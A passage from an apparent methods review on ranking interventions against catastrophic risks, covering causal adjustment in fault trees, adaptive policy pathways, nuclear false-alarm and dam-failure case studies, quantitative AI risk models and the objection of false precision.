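P(*Y* given do(*X*)) = the sum over all *z* of P(*Y* given *X*, *z*) × P(*z*),

where "do" marks an imposed value. Here *X* is surveillance, *Y* is failed containment and *z* is the kind of region. The formula is valid if *z* accounts for everything that influences both *X* and *Y*.

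The old conditional probabilities of 0.20 and 0.05 therefore still hold under the new programme, but the 17% does not. The same reasoning applies to most interventions in a fault tree, which make an event less likely instead of fixing its value. For example, a laboratory safety programme changes the probability of an accidental escape. If the programme affects other events only through escapes, the analyst can keep the probability of every other event given its direct causes.

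That condition fails if local authorities relax because they know about the programme, which adds a new causal arrow from the programme to containment. The analyst cannot estimate the strength of this effect from the old data, because it did not exist when the data were collected. For each event that an intervention is not supposed to affect, the analyst should ask whether anyone who influences the event has a reason to behave differently. The old probabilities are safer to use for asteroids, whose paths do not depend on whether astronomers are tracking them, than for terrorists, laboratories or health authorities.

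### Structures that change with time

Some changes of structure are predictable enough to include in the model. Cai describes climate models with a tipping point, such as the irreversible collapse of an ice sheet. In each period, the probability of passing it is

1 − exp(−λ × max(0, *T* − *T*₀)),

where *T* is the amount of warming, *T*₀ is the level below which tipping cannot happen, and λ sets how quickly the danger grows above that level. Before and after the event, different equations describe the damage.

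The best policy can change abruptly when the event happens, because the change in structure can weaken or strengthen the case for the same intervention. While tipping is still avoidable, the estimated damage from an extra tonne of emissions is much higher in the models with tipping than in a model without it, because the tonne might set off the collapse. The estimate drops as soon as the collapse begins, since the collapse can no longer be prevented. But in a model with five interacting tipping points, passing one can raise the estimate by making the others more likely.

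If the causal structure may change, the government can choose a plan that changes with it. Suppose laboratory safety cuts the annual risk of catastrophe by 10 in a million while accidents are the main danger, but by only 1 in a million once a new technology makes deliberate release the main danger. Surveillance cuts it by 6 in a million either way. The government can fund only one at a time. The technology has a 50% chance of arriving after ten years, and otherwise will not arrive within the thirty-year period.

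| Plan | No change | Change after ten years | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory safety throughout | 300 | 120 | 210 |
| Surveillance throughout | 180 | 180 | 180 |
| Laboratory safety, then switch as soon as the change comes | 300 | 220 | 260 |
| Laboratory safety, then switch five years after the change | 300 | 195 | 247.5 |

Even a slow switch is better than either fixed plan, and it remains better with some false alarms. If the government also switched by mistake after fifteen years in one out of five cases where no change occurred, the mean for the last plan would fall only to 241.5.

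All 100 policies that Rennels and colleagues considered set emission cuts in advance and never adjust them, whatever people learn about the damage from warming. A policy that cut emissions fast at first and could slow down later might have had less regret than any of them, though perhaps not if slow policies lock in most of the expensive mistakes before anyone notices.

Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues turned the idea into a planning method in 2013, under the name *dynamic adaptive policy pathways*. It has been most influential in managing floods and water supplies. The planners:

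1. work out under what conditions each intervention would stop meeting its goal;
2. draw a map of the interventions that could follow it, including which choices would close off others;
3. choose a first step that keeps good later options open;
4. pick indicators to monitor, and set a *trigger* for each, meaning a value at which the next step begins.

The trigger has to come well before the failure, because the next step takes time. Suppose a flood barrier stops being adequate when the sea has risen by 100 centimetres, and a new one takes twenty years to build. If the sea rises by 1 centimetre a year, work has to start when the rise reaches 80 centimetres. If the rate could double, the trigger should be 60 centimetres. An earlier trigger reduces the risk of a flood but increases the risk of building a barrier before anyone needs it.

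Triggers are harder to design for catastrophes. A water company can wait for a few minor shortages before expanding a reservoir, whereas a government cannot wait for global pandemics before acting. It has to monitor events earlier in the tree, such as laboratory escapes, or the price of equipment that would make a deliberate release easier. If the danger could arrive faster than the next intervention can be put in place, no trigger will be early enough, and the government has to act before it knows whether the causal structure will change.

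### Noticing that the structure has changed

Indicators detect only the changes that planners expected. To catch others, Jackson and colleagues recommend recording the assumptions behind each parameter, the evidence for them, and how confident the analysts are in them. When news arrives, the people maintaining the model can then see which assumptions it affects. The workshop participants generally thought that the model should be updated in response to such news, not only on a fixed schedule. For AI risk, this news might include the release of a much more capable system or the discovery of a new type of attack.

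The data may also stop fitting the model. If the model gives local containment a failure probability of 0.20 and containment then fails in 7 of the next 12 outbreaks, something is probably wrong, because a result at least that bad would occur by chance only about 0.4% of the time. But the same structure with a higher failure probability would explain the result as well as a changed structure would, so the analyst should first check whether any value within the experts' range fits.

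Patterns between events are more informative about structure than the frequency of each event alone. Suppose the tree treats two safeguards as independent and gives each a failure probability of 0.1. In fifty drills, each fails five times, as expected, so an analyst who checked the probabilities one by one would see nothing unusual. But the safeguards fail together in four of the drills, when independence would predict about one joint failure per hundred drills. The joint failures suggest a common cause or a link from one safeguard to the other.

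Some observations are impossible according to the tree. For example, a virus might reach several countries without any of the listed kinds of release, or an outbreak might end although both safeguards failed. Changing the parameters cannot make these events possible, so the analyst has to add a route or alter a gate. Even one such case deserves an investigation, which should begin by checking whether the records are correct.

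The analyst can then look for what the surprising cases have in common. If all four joint failures happened during the same strike by health workers, the strike belongs in the tree as a common cause. If they are spread evenly over the fifty drills, the two safeguards may always have depended on each other. If they all came after the two agencies moved to a shared computer system, the structure probably changed then, and earlier data are now a poor guide to how often both will fail.

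## How the method has been used on catastrophic risks

Analysts have applied parts of this procedure to several large hazards, but have seldom applied all of it to one decision. Barrett's comparison of asteroid tracking with stockpiled food covered every step from model to ranking, but used notional inputs. Studies of nuclear war and of dam failure start from real systems, and in both, assumptions made before sampling strongly influenced which measure looked best.

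### False alarms and nuclear war

Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, modelled the annual probability that the United States or Russia would mistake a false alarm for a nuclear attack and launch missiles in response. They left out deliberate first strikes and unauthorised launches.

Their model follows the American warning procedure. If one sensor system detects signs of an attack, operators investigate. If a second system confirms the signs, officers hold a "threat assessment conference". If they are highly confident that the attack is real, they brief the president, who must decide whether to launch before the incoming missiles could disrupt a coordinated response. The president might have half an hour if the missiles came from another continent, and almost no time if a submarine fired them from near the coast. Barrett and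 colleagues assumed that Russian procedures work roughly the same way.

In Barrett and colleagues' fault tree, false alarms come either from ordinary mishaps, such as bad weather, a faulty computer chip or a training tape loaded at the wrong time, or from a terrorist nuclear attack that looks like a strike by the other country. In calm periods, war starts only if a serious false alarm occurs, is promoted to the highest level and leads to a decision to launch. A crisis adds another route, because the researchers assumed that both countries would act on evidence from one type of sensor instead of two. An alarm from a single system can then start a war if operators fail to resolve it in time.

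They treated these events as *Poisson processes*, meaning that they occur at random at a constant average rate. The rate of mistaken launches by one route is the rate of false alarms multiplied by the probability of each later step. For example, using invented figures, if there is one serious false alarm a year, a 1% chance that it is promoted and a 1% chance that a promoted alarm leads to launch, there is an average of one mistaken launch every 10,000 years. Adding the rates for separate routes gives the total annual rate, λ, and the probability of at least one mistaken launch in a year is 1 − exp(−λ).

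Barrett and colleagues gave the uncertain inputs probability distributions and carried these through the tree by Monte Carlo sampling. The evidence for the inputs varied in quality. The public counts of American false alarms covered 1977 to 1983 and were thirty years old when the study appeared. Estimates for nuclear terrorism came partly from a survey of national security experts. No leader has launched missiles in response to a false alarm, so the probability that one would is largely a matter of judgement.

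That judgement is important, so they ran two versions of the model. In the base case, "Danger Calm", leaders might believe a false alarm at any time. In "Safe Calm", leaders would believe one only during a crisis, so calm periods add nothing to the risk.

Barrett and colleagues examined two ways of reducing the risk: helping the countries tell whether an initial event was a real submarine-launched attack, and lowering their level of alert for part of the time. Both reduced the probability of inadvertent war. An invented example shows how the choice between such options could depend on the version of the model. Suppose crises take up 1% of the time, and mistaken launches occur at a rate of 100 in a million per year during calm periods and 5,000 in a million per year during crises. Calm periods then contribute 99 in a million to the annual rate, and crises contribute 50. At equal cost, the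 countries could either lower their alert level in calm periods, which halves the calm rate, or gain more time to assess alarms, which cuts both rates by 30%.

| Option | Reduction in a million per year, Danger Calm | Reduction in a million per year, Safe Calm |
|---|---|---|
| Lower alert in calm periods | 49.5 | 0 |
| More time to assess alarms | 44.7 | 15 |

Lower alert is slightly better in one version and useless in the other, so it has the higher expected reduction only if the probability of Danger Calm is above about 76%.

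Barrett and colleagues wanted further analysis before recommending either of their options, because both could affect other risks, including intentional nuclear war. An option that lowers the probability of a mistaken launch by 15 in a million does net harm if it raises the probability of a deliberate attack by more than that. A fault tree for inadvertent war doesn't include deliberate attacks, so analysts can't use it to detect this harm.

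The probability of a crisis was also an outside input, so the tree contains no event that diplomacy could change. In the invented example, halving the time spent in crisis would reduce the risk by about 25 in a million in either version. It would be the best of the three options under Safe Calm, but an analyst who took the crisis rate as given would not have considered it.

To reduce the same risk, Barrett (2016) suggested in *False alarms, true dangers* that the United States consider visible changes to its forces that would make them less of a threat to Russia's ability to strike back. He also suggested avoiding further work on electromagnetic-pulse weapons that might seem aimed at Russian command systems. Measures like these would work mainly by changing how Russian leaders interpret an alarm, and there is very little evidence for estimating that effect.

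### Four measures for a Spanish dam

Dam failures are local disasters, but dam engineers have information that analysts of global catastrophes usually lack, such as cost estimates for their options and an official limit on the risk. *Accounting for climate change uncertainty in long-term dam risk management* (Fluixá-Sanmartín, Escuder-Bueno and colleagues, 2021) ranks four measures for reducing risk at the Santa Teresa dam in Spain. The risk there depends on future floods and water levels, and climate models give different projections of both.

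Researchers ran a risk model under 47 scenarios, each combining a climate projection with a path of future emissions. They compared the results with American guidelines, which limit the probability of failure to 1 in 10,000 a year and expected deaths to 0.001 a year. Urgent action was not needed in 2019 under any scenario, but more scenarios exceeded the limits by 2059.

For each scenario, they calculated what each measure would cost per statistical life saved over forty years. They then:

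1. drew 100 random sets of weights for the 47 scenarios;
2. computed each measure's weighted average cost per life under each set, and ranked the measures;
3. combined the 100 rankings in four different ways, such as averaging each measure's place or finding the ranking closest to all the others;
4. assumed that the top measure was in place, and repeated the process for the rest.

All four ways of combining the rankings gave the same order. The totals in this table are simple sums without discounting:

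| Measure | Initial cost | Annual cost | Total over 40 years | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall along the top of the dam | €479,413 | – | €0.48 million | 1 |
| Emergency plan | €601,528 | €30,076 | €1.80 million | 2 |
| Lower spillway and new gates | €2,817,365 | – | €2.82 million | 3 |
| Better gate maintenance | – | €82,750 | €3.31 million | 4 |

The analysis settled whether the wall or the spillway should come first. This had been unclear when Fluixá-Sanmartín and colleagues ranked the measures separately in each scenario, although the emergency plan was usually second and maintenance last. They regard the agreement among the methods as a sign of robustness and high confidence.

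The result under random weights is weaker evidence than it looks. Random weights spread over 47 scenarios mostly cancel out, so the weighted averages lie close to the plain average. Under two common ways of drawing such weights, the standard deviation of the weighted average is only about 8% or 14% of the standard deviation across the scenarios. If the differences between two measures are roughly normally distributed, a measure that does worse in 19 of the 47 scenarios can still have the better weighted average under at least 95% of the weightings. It is therefore unsurprising that equal weights gave the same order. A harder test would use weights that real people might defend, such as placing nearly all the weight on the high-emission scenarios. The method allows subjective weights, but the case study didn't use them.

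Averaging the *cost per life saved* also raises the problem with averaged ratios again, this time because the scenarios in which a measure saves the fewest lives have the most influence on the average. Suppose two measures each cost €1 million. The first saves 0.1 lives in a mild climate and 2 in a severe one, and the second saves 0.2 and 0.5. If the climates are equally likely, the first saves three times as many lives on average. But its cost per life is €10 million in the mild climate and €0.5 million in the severe one, for an average of €5.25 million. The second measure's average is €3.5 million, so the method would rank it first.

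The final order is also the order from cheapest to most expensive over the forty years, so someone could have guessed it from the prices alone. The risk model was still needed to establish that the cheap measures worked. In the model, the wall and the emergency plan together would bring every scenario below the limit on expected deaths in 2059. But the case gives little idea of how the method would perform when the most effective measure is also expensive.

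### What the AI risk models estimate

Companies that develop frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems, mostly manage catastrophic risk without estimating its probability. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, contrast this with the British nuclear industry, where a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable. AI companies usually set *capability thresholds* instead. Once a system can perform a certain dangerous task, the company adds safeguards or holds back the release. These thresholds don't account for how many people would misuse the capability or how well their targets could defend themselves. They therefore don't reflect any reduction in risk from interventions outside the company, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA.

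Researchers have built quantitative models to fill that gap, and the most developed ones concern cyberattacks. The method that Murray and colleagues published in December 2025 estimates annual damage with and without help from AI by multiplying four quantities: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. Researchers have used it to build nine models of cyber risk. Among the other work that Murray and colleagues review, Rodriguez and colleagues measure how far AI lowers the cost of the steps that take up at least a tenth of an attacker's resources. Righetti and Halstead work from hypothetical findings about biological weapons. In one case, they suppose that AI raises the share of science and engineering undergraduates who could make a virus as complex as influenza by ten percentage points, and they estimate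 how much more likely this would make an epidemic started by a lone terrorist.

None of these models, as Murray and colleagues describe them, ranks interventions by what they achieve for their cost. Murray and colleagues do expect such models to guide safeguards by revealing bottlenecks, the steps that limit an attacker most. But a bottleneck is not necessarily the best place to intervene, because when every step of an attack has to succeed, halving the chance of success at the hardest step reduces risk as much as halving it at the easiest.

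The models are more informative about one intervention, stopping an AI system from helping with a given step. Suppose AI raises the chance of success at one step from 0.1 to 0.4 and at another from 0.8 to 0.9. Blocking its help with the first step would cut the risk by 75%, and blocking its help with the second would cut it by 11%. Estimates of how much AI adds at each step therefore provide most of what an analyst needs to compare such safeguards. The analyst would still need to know how often users get around each safeguard, how much it costs, and how much legitimate work it prevents.

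Ziosi and colleagues discuss several techniques for choosing among options, including cost-benefit analysis and Robust Decision Making, and describe their suitability for frontier AI as "largely untested and highly context-dependent". They are more critical of cost-benefit analysis, which works poorly when uncertainty is high or harms are hard to quantify.

The choice of status quo is unsettled too. Many AI companies assess a new system by its *marginal risk*, the risk it adds to a baseline, which may be human performance, the company's previous system or a competitor's system. Ziosi and colleagues warn that shifting baselines can let the total risk grow unnoticed. If each new system is allowed to add up to 10% to the risk of the one before, ten successive releases can all pass and together multiply the risk by about 2.6.

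### Structure, validation and updating

Jackson and colleagues drew on a workshop of 22 experts for their September 2026 paper on modelling AI risk. Researchers have not agreed on which type of diagram suits which risk, and when two groups model the same scenario in different forms, their results are hard to compare.

Dependence between steps is a particular difficulty in estimating AI risk. A system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping that software avoid detection, so the chances of success at different steps rise together. Assuming independence therefore understates the chance that the whole attack succeeds, just as it understates the chance that similar safeguards all fail. Yet Jackson and colleagues report that most current models assume independence, partly because the number of pairwise relationships grows so fast, from 10 with five parameters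 to 45 with ten.

The workshop participants considered validation and updating among the least developed parts of the field. There are no past AI catastrophes to check a model against. Even for ordinary cyberattacks, reports of the damage conflict, and databases of software vulnerabilities typically don't record whether AI played a part.

Updating may become harder over time. To estimate how much risk AI adds, researchers need to know what attackers could do without it. As more attackers use AI in ways that outsiders can't see, past records will become a worse guide to that baseline. Researchers may then have to run experiments in which some volunteers work with AI and others without. If researchers use language models in place of scarce human experts, the risk estimates will come from the same models being assessed, or from closely related ones.

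Where outcomes are missing, Jackson and colleagues suggest internal checks. One is sensitivity analysis, which measures how far the results move when the inputs change. Another is to calculate *Shapley values*, which divide the credit for a result among the inputs, and see whether that division stays stable. These checks can expose a fragile model but can't establish that a stable one is correct, because a model that omits the main route to catastrophe may still give stable results.

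### Do robust choices turn out better?

For catastrophes, researchers cannot realistically compare the outcomes of decisions made by a robustness criterion with those of decisions made by expected value, because they would need far too many observations. In the pandemic case, the laboratory safety programme lowers the thirty-year probability of catastrophe from 1,000 to 700 in a million. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of statistical significance, researchers would need to observe about 150,000 thirty-year histories with the programme and as many without it. They would need even more to compare two good interventions, because the difference between them would be smaller.

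In simulations by Fan and colleagues, guarding against the worst plausible distribution helped a queue manager only when data were scarce. In Anderson and Zachary's simulated random trials, minimax regret did slightly worse than minimising expected cost.

These results are compatible because the designer of a simulation decides which futures occur. If the designer draws them from the distribution used in the expected-value analysis, choosing by expected value must do best on average. A robust choice can do better only if that distribution is wrong in a direction that favors it. In the four-intervention table used to compare criteria, expected value with equal weights selects A and minimax regret selects C. C does better than A only if the true probability of set 1 is below 16%, rather than the assumed 25%. If experts are as likely to put that probability 15 points too low as 15 points too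 high, A is still the better choice on average.

A criterion that relies less on experts' probability weights has a real advantage if experts consistently overestimate how likely the conditions are in which a favoured intervention works well, but it may have none if their errors are large and go both ways. Analysts could get evidence about these errors from past forecasts of ordinary outbreaks, floods or false alarms, although experts may make different errors about catastrophes.

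Analysts could also test criteria on *held-out* futures, which played no part in the choice. Holding back a random tenth of the sampled parameter sets would reveal little, since those sets come from the same distributions as the rest. Holding back a whole causal structure or one expert's estimates would be a harder test. With the hundred climate-economy models that Rennels and colleagues assembled, for example, an analyst could choose a policy using the models that share four of the five damage functions, then score it in the models that use the fifth. If minimax regret regularly beat equal weighting in such trials, that would be some reason to use it when a new structure might turn up, although the trials would cover only structures that somebody had already thought of.

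### The charge of false precision

A common objection is that nobody knows the probabilities and costs, and calculating with them makes guesses look like measurements. Ziosi and colleagues note that numerical scores can compress uncertainty and create a false sense of precision, particularly when people use them to compare different fields or allocate resources. Ranking interventions against catastrophe usually involves both comparing fields and allocating resources.

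Published figures give the objection some support. *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* (2025) estimates the benefits of halving all non-natural catastrophic risk over the next century. As background, it collects estimates of natural extinction risks. One puts the risk from asteroids and comets at about 1 in 100 million per year, while another gives an upper bound of about 1 in a billion for all natural risks combined. They can't both be right, because the estimate for asteroids and comets alone is ten times the upper bound for all natural risks. The paper treats them as rough approximations and works with a hundredfold range, which is reasonable, but a reader who saw only one of the figures wouldn't know how uncertain it was.

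The workshop participants worried that very detailed models would give a false sense of accuracy when the data are poor. If a model multiplies ten probabilities that are each 20% too high, the result is about six times the correct value, even though no single input looks unreasonable.

The usual reply is that people who decline to quantify still have to choose, and their choices depend on the same unknowns. Suppose a government that wants the most risk reduction for its money funds laboratory safety rather than surveillance, without any calculation. If the other estimates in the pandemic case are right, that choice makes sense only if the programme would prevent more than 20% of releases. The officials are relying on that assumption without having written it down, so nobody can challenge it. Murray and colleagues make the related point that numerical forecasts are easier to learn from when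 they are wrong. A forecast that AI will "significantly" increase damage from cyberattacks is hard to disprove, but if a model predicts a tenfold increase and the damage stays level, its makers know they have something to correct.

The reply is right that leaving out the numbers does not remove the assumptions, but that doesn't justify every number in a model. Choosing laboratory safety commits the government to the claim that its effect is more than 20%, not that it is 30% or that the probability of catastrophe is 0.0007. An analyst can avoid much of the false precision by reporting the claim about the threshold, which experts can argue about, and keeping the exact figures in the working papers. GCRI's *Risk & Decision Analysis* takes a position between quantifying everything and quantifying nothing so uncertain. It supports putting numbers on a risk, but only where there is a sufficiently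 rigorous basis for them. For a choice between interventions, the basis may need to be rigorous only near the switching value, which here is 20%. A range of 25 to 90% for the effect of laboratory safety is very imprecise, but it is enough to support the choice because all of it lies above 20%.
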